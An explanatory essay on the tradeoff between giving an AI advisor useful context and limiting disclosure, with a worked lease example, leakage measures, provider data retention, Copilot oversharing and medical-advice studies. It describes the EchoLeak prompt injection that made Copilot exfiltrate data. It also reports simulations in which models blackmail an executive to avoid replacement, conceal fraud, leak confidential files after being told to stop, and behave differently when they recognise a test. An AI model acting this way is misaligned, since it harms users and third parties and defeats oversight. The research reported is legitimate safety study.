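# How much to tell an AI advisor: the tradeoff between useful context and limited disclosure

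## What is the tradeoff, and how can it be put in numbers?

An AI advisor is a language model that a person or organisation asks for a recommendation they will act on, such as whether to take a job offer, how to word a will or which supplier to drop. The model has broad general knowledge, but its only information about the asker's situation is what someone supplies. Everything it receives besides the question is its context. The right context usually improves the advice, but it may also contain a diagnosis, a pending divorce or an unannounced merger, and each copy shared adds to the risk that the wrong person will read it.

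Yang and Iqbal (2026) write in *PromptPET* that with AI services, "disclosure is a precondition for utility". A cloud model, meaning one that an outside provider runs, has to receive the prompt in readable form before it can answer, whereas the maker of a web browser can do its job without a copy of what people type into a page. Yang and Iqbal put the combined users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at over a billion, and they expect those users to reveal more about health, money and relationships in a conversation than in a search box.

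### How context arrives, and who may learn it

The asker gives an AI advisor details by typing them into the prompt or attaching a file. A retrieval system may search a store of documents and add the passages closest to the question. Memory carries facts over from earlier conversations. The model also reads results from tools such as databases, calendars and outside services. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models these inputs as a prompt plus an "information set" of past messages, shared memory, retrieved documents and observations. In the paper's model, the prompt and the information set together determine a probability distribution from which the answer is randomly drawn, so anything in either can in principle appear in the output.

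An agent is a model that can search, read and act through tools as well as answer. The person asking no longer chooses each detail the model sees. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in their survey *Agents That Know Too Much* that a file usually carries no access rules of its own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. The agent also writes its own queries and retrieves more than it reports, and nobody inspects each step.

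The provider is the obvious party who may learn the context. Yang and Iqbal assume an "honest but curious" provider, which answers correctly but also builds a profile of the user. They add that the provider may train on a prompt, keep it for human review after the user has deleted it, share it with other companies, or have to preserve it under a legal order. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, draw the boundary between a trusted local environment and everything beyond it. In one of their examples, a company gives its staff a work assistant that runs on the company's own infrastructure but calls a third party's model. The model is outside the boundary even though the company's servers are inside it, and this is easy to forget when the assistant has the company's logo on it.

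When an agent uses tools, more parties can receive the user's data. *ToolMinimize* (2026) considers tool operators who do what the agent asks but keep the data they receive for profiling or resale, and parties who combine data from several tool calls in one session. Colleagues differ from these recipients because they may have a right to only some of the material. *CI-Work* (2026) models an agent that searches one employee's private store and writes to someone else. For each task, it separates essential items, which the message needs, from sensitive ones, which that recipient should not get. Attackers may steal stored data or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow.

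The list should include the model separately from the company that runs it, because either can expose information even if the other handles it properly. For example, the model could put a confidential plan into an email to the wrong person, or the provider's logs could leak.

People have four main ways to limit disclosure. Redaction removes a sensitive detail or replaces it with a placeholder. Abstraction replaces the detail, or the whole situation, with a more general description. In an example from *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), redaction changes "New York" to "[GEOLOCATION]", while abstraction changes it to "a city in the U.S." Local deployment runs the model on hardware that the user or organisation controls, so the context never goes to an outside provider. Need-to-know access lets the model open only what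 the task requires. Of 11 publicly available privacy tools that Ganesh and colleagues examined, close to half relied on local deployment. The others either cleaned up the prompt or ran the model in sealed hardware with cryptographic protection.

Each response makes the advice worse, costs money or takes effort. Weighing these drawbacks against the protection requires measuring both.

### A lease and a secret

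Suppose a firm rents the site of one of its plants and the lease is running out. The directors have privately decided whether the plant will close. The property office, which does not know their decision, asks an AI advisor whether to renew the lease and will follow the recommendation. Renewing would earn the firm 2 million if the plant stays open and cost it 5 million if the plant closes. If the lease lapses, the firm neither gains nor loses. Anyone outside the boardroom puts the chance of closure at 20%.

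Without the secret, the advisor should recommend renewal, because the expected value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 million. With the secret, it recommends renewal only if the plant is staying. The firm then gets 2 million in 80% of cases and zero in the rest, or 1.6 million on average. The difference of 1.0 million is the value of information, which is the expected value of deciding with a fact minus the expected value of deciding without it. All of it comes from the closure cases, which occur one time in five and in which knowing the secret saves the firm 5 million.

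Suppose the directors instead give the advisor a vaguer warning, that "needs may change", in every closure case and in a quarter of the others. The warning then goes out in 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 40% of cases, and the plant is closing in half of those. Anyone who hears it should therefore raise their estimate of the closure risk from 20% to 50%. At 50%, renewal has an expected value of −1.5 million, so the advisor recommends letting the lease lapse. In the other 60% of cases, the advisor hears nothing and can infer that the plant is certainly staying, so renewal brings in 2 million. The average across all cases is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 million. The vague warning is worth 0.6 million, more than half of what the full secret is worth, and it never confirms a closure to anyone.

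Full disclosure also risks a leak. Suppose a leak of a real closure plan costs 20 million because skilled staff leave early and customers look elsewhere. If the chance of a leak is q, the expected cost of full disclosure is 0.2 × 20 × q, or 4q million. Full disclosure gains 1.0 million, so it is worthwhile only if q is below 25%.

Whether the vague warning does better depends on how much harm a rumour does. If each leaked warning costs 2 million, the expected cost is 0.4 × 2 × q, or 0.8q million. Telling the advisor everything is then best if the chance of a leak is below 12.5%, the warning is best between 12.5% and 75%, and saying nothing is best above 75%. If each leaked warning costs 10 million, the expected cost is 4q million, the same as for the plan itself, and the warning is never the best choice. A leaked warning then does half the damage of a leaked plan, but the warning is sent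 twice as often because of false alarms. The warning therefore helps only where a rumour does much less than half the harm of a confirmed secret. That is plausible for a plant closure and less so for, say, a politician's medical condition.

The payoffs of the lease are easy enough to estimate, but the chance and cost of a leak are much harder, and the conclusion depends heavily on those two estimates.

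### How much did the message give away?

One can also leave money out of it and measure the disclosure directly. There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree.

A common measure is mutual information, the average number of bits by which a message reduces uncertainty about a secret. For someone who initially puts the chance of closure at 20%, the decision carries 0.72 bits, and the vague warning reveals 0.32 of them. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) prove in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* that, for any bounded way of scoring an adversary's guesses, seeing the message improves the average score by at most a constant times the square root of the mutual information. This is a reason to trust the measure, since keeping it near zero means that no adversary scored this way gains much.

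Another approach measures leakage by how much a message helps an adversary. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow*, a 2018 paper on quantitative information flow, lists the actions open to an adversary and the gain from each, and defines leakage as the increase in the adversary's best expected gain after seeing the message. This is the same value-of-information calculation, done for the adversary.

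Comparing the broad warning above with a narrower one shows how the measures diverge. The directors give the narrower warning in four-fifths of closure cases and one-eighth of the others, and it is worth exactly as much to the firm as the broad one.

| What the advisor hears | Expected value (millions) | Highest belief in closure | Bits given away | Chance that a snoop guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
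| Nothing | 0.6 | 20% | 0 | 80% |
| Broad warning | 1.2 | 50% | 0.32 | 80% |
| Narrow warning | 1.2 | 62% | 0.25 | 86% |
| The whole secret | 1.6 | 100% | 0.72 | 100% |

Which warning discloses more depends on what the leakage measure counts. The narrow warning discloses less in bits, but more when measured by the strongest suspicion it can create or by how often a snoop can guess the directors' decision. The broad warning discloses nothing by the guessing measure, since a snoop who always bets on "staying" is right 80% of the time with or without it. This clearly understates the disclosure, because a landlord who now puts the chance of leaving at 50% instead of 20% will negotiate differently. *A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (Kamatsuka, Yoshida and Matsushima, 2022) lists the properties that a sensible leakage measure should have. One is that it equals zero only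 when the message and the secret are unrelated, and the paper notes that a guessing-based measure can fail this test.

Under all the measures they discuss, processing a message cannot increase what it reveals. A provider cannot work out the closure plan from "needs may change" alone, however clever its analysis. But it may also hold other information, such as last month's question about severance pay.

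### A floor on usefulness or a ceiling on disclosure

Most of the formal work states the tradeoff in one of two ways. The first sets a minimum utility, meaning how good the answer has to be, and looks for the least disclosure that achieves it. Zhou and colleagues write it as

maximise privacy(message) subject to utility(answer) ≥ γ,

where γ is the lowest acceptable quality. They leave both measures open, and build on this a search for the most heavily redacted prompt that still gets an acceptable answer. It is a mathematical version of data minimisation, the rule that nobody should use more information than a stated purpose needs.

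Makhdoumi and colleagues had earlier proposed a more general version of this formulation, called the privacy funnel. A user has private data S and related data X that they are willing to share. They send a distorted version of X, called Y, which must carry at least R bits of information about X and as few as possible about S. The recipient is both the analyst who helps the user and the adversary who may infer S, which fairly describes a cloud provider. The model also covers a case that redaction tends to miss. The property office might share next year's headcount forecast, which nobody considers secret, and a sharp drop in it would reveal the closure.

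The second formulation sets a limit on disclosure and looks for the most useful message within that limit. Kamatsuka and colleagues trace it to Ruslan Stratonovich's work in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Stratonovich defined the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that a decision-maker can get from a message whose leakage stays under a given limit. In *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints*, Zamani (2026) gives each possible message its own leakage budget instead of limiting the average, so some messages can reveal a little while others must reveal nothing.

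The lease shows how the two fit together. Suppose the directors insist that nobody who reads the message should ever put closure above some ceiling c. The most useful rule is then to warn in every closure case and add just enough false alarms to hold the listener at c. Warnings go out in 0.2/c of cases, and in all the others the plant is certainly staying and renewal earns 2 million. The best attainable value is 2 × (1 − 0.2/c) million:

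- a ceiling of 40% allows 1.0 million;
- 50% allows 1.2 million, and the best message is the broad warning;
- 80% allows 1.5 million;
- 100% allows the full 1.6 million.

Below about 29%, renewal remains the better choice even after a warning, so no message can change the decision and the value stays at 0.6 million. Small disclosures can therefore add no value, which is a reason to be wary of compromises that reveal a little of everything.

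Reading the list from left to right gives the second formulation, in which a ceiling of 50% yields 1.2 million. Reading it from right to left gives the first, in which 50% is the lowest ceiling that allows 1.2 million. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes the general version, a region of achievable pairs of leakage and distortion with the best pairs along its edge. Both formulations pick a point on that edge.

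They still lead to different habits. Lahjouji and Colaco report that most production systems fix the privacy budget first and accept whatever accuracy it allows. They think the reverse order is natural when an answer drives a consequential decision, since it guarantees the answer's quality. *Towards Practical Differential Privacy in Data Analysis* (2022) reaches a similar view from practice, where product requirements often set hard limits on accuracy and privacy has to fit around them. For AI advice, it seems more sensible to let the stakes decide which limit to set first. A patient asking about a drug interaction wants the answer to meet a minimum standard of quality. A board that could lose 20 million from a leak and gain at most 1 million from better advice has more reason to start by limiting disclosure.

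A third option drops the hard limits and maximises a weighted sum of usefulness and privacy. Yang and Zhu do this for an agent that works on company data, and let the designer choose the weight on privacy. The 25% threshold in the lease example came from this kind of calculation, with the weight set by the cost of a leak. This approach is the most flexible but also the most demanding, because somebody has to decide how much keeping the secret is worth.

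### Why an ideal decision-maker never loses by free information

In the lease example, each additional true detail either improved the decision or left it unchanged, so the leak was the only reason to withhold anything. This result holds for ideal decision-makers in general, under conditions that matter a good deal for AI advisors.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in 1967, and Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, sets it out step by step. Take the option that looks best now. Its expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities across all the things one might learn. In each of those cases the decision-maker can stay with that option or switch to a better one. So the average after learning cannot be lower:

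Σ p(E) × max EU(option given E) ≥ max EU(option),

where E runs over the possible pieces of evidence and EU is expected utility. The two sides are equal only if some single option is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. Information can still mislead in a particular case. What it cannot do is make a decision worse on average, as judged beforehand.

The mathematician David Blackwell had already asked more broadly when one source of information is better than another for every decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines one source as more informative than another if, whatever the available actions and losses, any pattern of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second source is a noisy copy of the first, meaning that someone could produce the second from the first without looking at the facts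 again. The 1951 paper proved the converse only for two possible states of the world, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a more general treatment.

The broad warning is a noisy copy of the secret. It matches the directors' decision, except that when the plant is staying it gives a false alarm one time in four. The warning therefore can't be more useful than the secret to an ideal advisor, whatever the payoffs. Likewise, a redacted or abstracted prompt made from the original alone can't be more useful to such an advisor than the original. But which of two partial disclosures is more useful, such as two censored versions of a file, often depends on the decision they are for. If a bad renewal cost 10 million instead of 5 million, the broad warning would be worth 1.2 million and the narrow one 1.0 million. If it cost 3 million, the narrow warning would be worth more than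 the broad one, at 1.28 million.

Good's result needs the following assumptions, most of which Neth spells out:

- The information is true.
- It costs nothing. The options and their payoffs are the same after learning as before.
- The choice does not itself affect which state of the world obtains.
- The decision-maker maximises expected utility with precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that the theorem does not carry over to people whose beliefs are imprecise, given the plausible existing decision theories for such people.
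- The decision-maker is certain to update by conditionalisation, which means adopting as new beliefs exactly what the old ones implied, given the evidence.

Neth argues against the last of these, because someone who gives even a small probability to updating badly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. The link between valuing information and updating correctly also runs the other way. According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), an agent must update in the Bayesian way if it always prefers more information and there is always some decision where it can exploit strictly more information.

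For an AI advisor, the second assumption fails if a leak is possible. The updating assumption is also doubtful, since a language model may not weigh evidence as the theorem requires, and models sometimes give worse answers with more context. Neth also mentions in a footnote that the argument does not work when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing, as anyone deciding what to tell an advisor does. Even if the theorem holds for the directors' own learning, it does not guarantee that the advisor will use the plan well.

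The value of a piece of context to a real advisor has to be measured, and it can be negative. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) study this for human decision-makers who may or may not see a piece of supporting information. They define the information's value in each case as the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. If only a fixed share of cases can get the information, the best rule is to show it where this value is highest, and never where it is below zero. Nobody can observe one person making the same decision both with and without the information, so they estimate its value from different people who saw the same case under the two conditions. A rule built on these estimates can do worse than showing nothing, but the paper proves a limit on how much worse.

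In two user studies, the rule did as well as or better than letting participants choose when to see the information. A follow-up analysis suggested that the advantage varied between tasks partly because people may be less likely to follow advice they didn't ask for. The same subtraction works when the information goes to a model instead of a person. One can run the question with and without the context, score both recommendations, and take the difference.

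## What can go wrong when an AI advisor is told too much?

In the lease example, whether to tell the advisor about the closure depended on q, the chance of a leak. Nobody has a good general estimate of q, and a single figure would probably mislead, because a confidential detail can cause harm in several unrelated ways. The provider may keep it and later have to hand it over. The model may infer facts that the asker never stated. A colleague may come across the detail, an attacker may extract it, or the model may use it against the person who supplied it. Some of these harms have occurred in real use, others so far only in experiments.

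### The provider keeps a copy

A conversation with a cloud model usually leaves a record on the provider's servers, and how long it stays there depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company removes chats that consumers delete from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. Some business customers have an agreement that OpenAI will never log their prompts or the answers.

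The legal exception soon affected many people. The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over copyright, and in 2025 the court ordered the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including those users had deleted. The order also covered most traffic through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model. OpenAI fought the order, and its obligations ended on September 26, 2025. In late October it still held some data from April to September, which it says only a small legal and security team can open.

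The plaintiffs also asked to read 120 million of the chats, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million with identifying details removed. The 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

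Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains the judges' reasoning. Chats that reproduce none of the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Both judges thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting the parties' use of the material protected users' privacy enough. Stein also distinguished the chats from secret wiretap recordings because users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

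The 20 million chats excluded those of OpenAI's business, education and API customers, so the property office would have been safer with a company account than with an analyst's personal one. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that an employer may not know what its staff have typed into consumer tools.

A provider may also show chats to people the user never thought of, or expose the chats by accident. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent. Some accidental exposures are well established. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet.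 Its more than one million log entries included chat histories.

A provider can also go bankrupt and try to sell its users' chats. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that information about 21 million or so users was up for sale, at least 2.1 million of them minors. The data includes chat logs, locations and "risk scores". Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Many states and a Justice Department official asked the court to appoint an ombudsman to advise on users' privacy, and the judge encouraged the appointment but did not require it.

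On December 2, Character.ai named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid over $32 million for the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. The new owner will run the service and receive user information so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. Accounts and data belonging to users under 18 will not transfer. The court has not yet approved the deal, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8, 2026.

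The company's distinction is fair but may not comfort users much. Someone who confided in a chatbot in 2024 chose to trust one company with the conversation, and another company will probably hold it by January.

People have lost control of what they told a model, but it is much harder to find a user who lost a job or a negotiation because of it. Such harm may be rare or just difficult to trace to a chat log.

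### The model infers what nobody wrote

Removing names from a chat protects its author only if the rest of the text doesn't identify them. Before 2023, researchers studying privacy in language models mostly asked whether a model would repeat personal data from its training text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked what a model could infer about a writer from text in its prompt.

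In an example from Staab and colleagues, someone complains about getting stuck at a "hook turn" on the way to work. A language model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane. On real Reddit profiles, the best model's first guess at an attribute such as location, income or sex was right about 85% of the time. The researchers found that anonymising the text was not an effective defence. They also examined chatbots that draw out personal details through harmless-looking questions.

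This is consistent with the rule that processing a message cannot increase the information it contains. The hook turn was always evidence of Melbourne, but few readers would have recognised it, and fewer would have gone through thousands of posts looking for such clues. A model can do that easily and can also combine clues from separate conversations.

People who ask for advice are especially exposed to inferences about things they haven't disclosed, because they explain their circumstances at length. Good advice often depends on these inferences. For example, an advisor can give a better answer to a food safety question if it infers from the question that the user may be pregnant. But it would be an intrusion for the provider to make the same guess for an advertising profile, and the user couldn't tell from the model's answer that this had happened.

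More recent work extends the problem to agents with memory. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy, reports that Wang and colleagues recovered private information from an agent's memory by sending it queries, without access to its internals. It also describes work by Pan and colleagues on how the skills an agent learns can retain sensitive information from earlier interactions. A fact someone supplied for one task may then surface in another, perhaps for another person.

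The evidence that such inferences are accurate comes from tests, though the tests used real people's writing. There seems to be no well-documented case of a provider harming someone with facts inferred from their requests for advice. But at least some providers probably do infer facts about their users. Character.AI's data includes "risk scores", which the company presumably worked out itself, since users don't supply them.

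### A colleague asks an innocent question

Inside an organisation, a colleague may come across secret information without looking for it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has become the standard example. It shows an employee only organisational material that the employee already has permission to view. But John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended.

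Such permissions build up because they are convenient. Somebody shares a site with the whole company to save time, creates a link that works for anyone, or adds a group to a folder and never reviews who is in it. For years this did limited damage, because an employee had to suspect that a file existed and then spend hours finding it. Copilot searches everything the employee can access on every request, so it can turn up files the employee didn't know existed. John reports that Microsoft itself calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

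In the lease example, suppose the board's paper on the closure sits in a folder open to all staff. An analyst in the property office asks Copilot whether to renew the lease, and Copilot, without breaching any permission, cites the plan to close the plant in its answer. This problem is difficult partly because the search that leaked the plan also made the recommendation right.

It is unclear how often this happens. The TikTok sketch in John's title, in which Copilot helps an employee write her goals and reveals that her job is about to end, is fiction. But Michael Bargury, technology chief at the security startup Zenity, told John that the firm had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells tools for monitoring agents, and Bargury named no customer, so his statement is reasonable evidence that such leaks occur, but not good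 evidence of how often. Benchmarks such as *CI-Work* measure leakage by workplace agents in simulations, but there seems to be no comparable count from live workplaces.

Organisations can block Copilot from processing confidential emails, even for someone entitled to read them, by labelling the emails confidential and setting a data loss prevention policy for that label. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that, despite this protection, a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the fault first came to light on January 21, 2026, and Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February.

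The fault let the AI process emails that the organisations concerned had decided it should not process. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft regarded this as a "non-issue". That view has some merit, because the summaries drew on folders the user could already open, so the fault alone did not show the emails to a colleague. Still, a company that gives an agent access to its most sensitive mail and uses labels to stop the agent from processing it is relying on code that can fail without any visible sign.

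### An attacker writes to the model

Prompt injection can let an outsider use all this access. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it retrieves as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell the user's instructions apart from text in a document that looks like instructions. An attacker who can get text into the model's input can therefore try to direct it.

EchoLeak, which security researchers disclosed in June 2025, worked this way against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee doesn't have to click on anything. When they later ask Copilot about a related matter, it retrieves the email along with genuine internal documents. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and puts internal information into a web address, which the software loads automatically, sending the information to the attacker's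 server. John recalls that the researchers called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

An attack like this needs an agent that can read private material, reads text from strangers and has some way to send data out. The more the agent can read, the more there is to steal. Careless file sharing becomes more dangerous, because a folder open to all staff is now within reach of anyone who can fool one employee's assistant. Being careful about what they type doesn't help the employee, because the attacker gets whatever the agent can open, including files the employee has never seen.

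EchoLeak was a working attack on a widely used product, but researchers found it and Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, so the attack is evidence of a real weakness but not of actual theft.

### The model uses what it has read

In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an experiment in which models used private information against the company they worked for. Anthropic calls it *agentic misalignment* when a model pursues its own course against the wishes of the people it serves. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the work, describes the experiment's design.

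The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. Each model learned from the company's email that the company was adopting a global outlook, that a newer model was about to replace it, and that the executive behind the change was hiding an affair. Other messages ruled out milder responses, for example by indicating that the remaining decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. The researchers counted a run as blackmail only if another model judged it to be blackmail and an automatic check found both the right email addresses and threatening words.

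Every model used blackmail in at least some runs. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In some runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that the threat was unethical and made it anyway.

The models could use the affair as leverage only because they could read the mail. But knowing about it was not enough to make them use it. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

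Critics objected that this chain of events is too bizarre to have a clear real-life counterpart. Some also questioned the instructions, which told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. That wording seems to invite self-preservation, although models reportedly still resorted to blackmail in the original scenario without it. Anthropic itself had stressed that it forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the purpose of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Defenders reply that a model should refuse to blackmail anyone even in a contrived situation.

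The experiment shows that a model could find a damaging fact among routine messages, recognize how it could use that fact, and act without anyone asking it to. We can infer almost nothing from the 96% figure about how often an assistant with access to real mail would blackmail somebody.

#### Later models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the same test. The longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the original failure to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of a model using tools. Training on scenarios that resembled the test lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve behaviour on a separate set of tests. Training the model to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas worked better and carried over to other situations.

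For two of these models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, a blackmail rate of zero is weak evidence, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios resembling the test. In Haiku 4.5's system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic also wrote that the model often said it was being tested, and that the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers later suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. The zeros for later models are more reassuring, since Anthropic did not train those models on similar scenarios.

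Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in 2026 models, and several involved disclosure. In one simulation, an agent on a startup founder's laptop finds signs that the founder is cheating investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped to conceal the evidence in some runs. In another run, it passed facts from the founder's files to a lawyer and then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The warning was irreversible and relied on private information, and if the model had misread the accounts, it would have ruined an innocent user. Although many people would sympathise with the warning, Lynch and colleagues think the model should have refused to help any further instead.

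In a second simulation, a model working inside an AI company finds evidence that the company has misreported a safety result. Thirteen models each went through the simulation 20 times. In 9 of the 260 runs, the model sent confidential information outside the company without permission, and three of those runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. These figures leave out subtler behaviour. In one run of an earlier version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found its outgoing email blocked, so it gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a post for an outside channel.

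The person harmed may be someone other than the user. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched an ex-wife's synced files to build a case for a divorce settlement. In another, it found a confidential personnel file so that its user could blackmail a fellow board member. The models and scenarios came from a deliberate search for failures, so these results don't estimate how often such things happen in practice.

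In one well-known, related real incident, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. The volunteer was a stranger to the agent, though, and the good evidence of models using private context against their own users or employers still comes from simulations.

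#### Does personal data make a model more persuasive?

A model, or a company that controls one, could also use what it knows about people to change their minds. The research appears to conflict. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a short profile of the participant, including details such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with a profile had about 81% higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement with its position than a human opponent without one. Without a profile, GPT-4 did not do detectably better than the humans.

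Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, showed political messages written by GPT-4 to more than 8,500 people and found that messages tailored to the reader were not detectably more persuasive than the others. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on live conversations with nearly 77,000 participants. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's views, while the way developers trained and prompted the model made a much larger difference.

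The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies make different comparisons. The 81% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with a profile to a human without one, so it combines the effect of the profile with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Hackenburg's studies, which are much larger, compare models with and without personal data, and that is the comparison that matters for deciding what to disclose. A few demographic facts therefore probably add little to a model's persuasiveness. But an advisor may know about someone's debts, their quarrels at work and which arguments have persuaded them before. None of these experiments gave a model anything like a mailbox or a year of conversations, and the participants were discussing public issues rather than asking for advice about their own lives.

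## How much worse is advice when context is withheld?

Keeping a fact from an AI advisor avoids the harms of disclosure but may make the advice worse. Most studies that compare advice with and without a fact are about health. A few are about law, fewer about finance, and hardly any about business. Nearly all of them cover people who forgot a detail or didn't know it mattered, rather than people who withheld it on purpose.

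### What patients leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios prepared by doctors, such as one where a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema and has to decide whether to go to bed, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Participants said what they would do and which conditions they suspected. Some consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

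The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group.

Missing context explains only part of this 60-point drop. Bean and colleagues also checked which conditions each model mentioned in the conversations. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its chats with participants, a loss of 29 points. Participants then left correct suggestions out of their final answers, which accounted for a further loss of at least 31 points. For Llama 3 the two losses were about equal, and for Command R+ the first was about 18 points and the second at least 38. Participants understandably had trouble picking out the correct suggestions, since the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions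 per conversation and only about a third were right.

Even the first loss is not entirely due to missing facts. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. But the models also handled similar messages inconsistently. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. One participant seems to have withheld information deliberately, to check the model's suggestions against it later.

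The gap was smaller for the choice of what to do. The models chose correctly in 56.3% of cases when they had the full scenario, compared with fewer than 44.2% for participants using them. The models were mediocre at this task even with every fact, so there was less room for missing facts to make their advice worse.

These models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. But no model can take account of a stiff neck that nobody mentions. Doctors also depend on what patients tell them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, agreed with the final one in 66 cases. Doctors get much of that history by asking for it. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*,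 physicians' first replies to patients were often a series of questions, while chatbots tended to list possible explanations and add an occasional question.

### Who lacks the context, the advisor or the judge?

Other studies score advice for safety, and their results are easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who wants to lose weight to skip breakfast. A judge who knows nothing about the person calls the advice safe, while a judge who knows that the person has had an eating disorder calls the same advice dangerous. The difference between the scores shows that the advice was poorly suited to this person, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would have given better advice if it had known about the disorder. Testing that requires telling the chatbot about the disorder and scoring its new advice.

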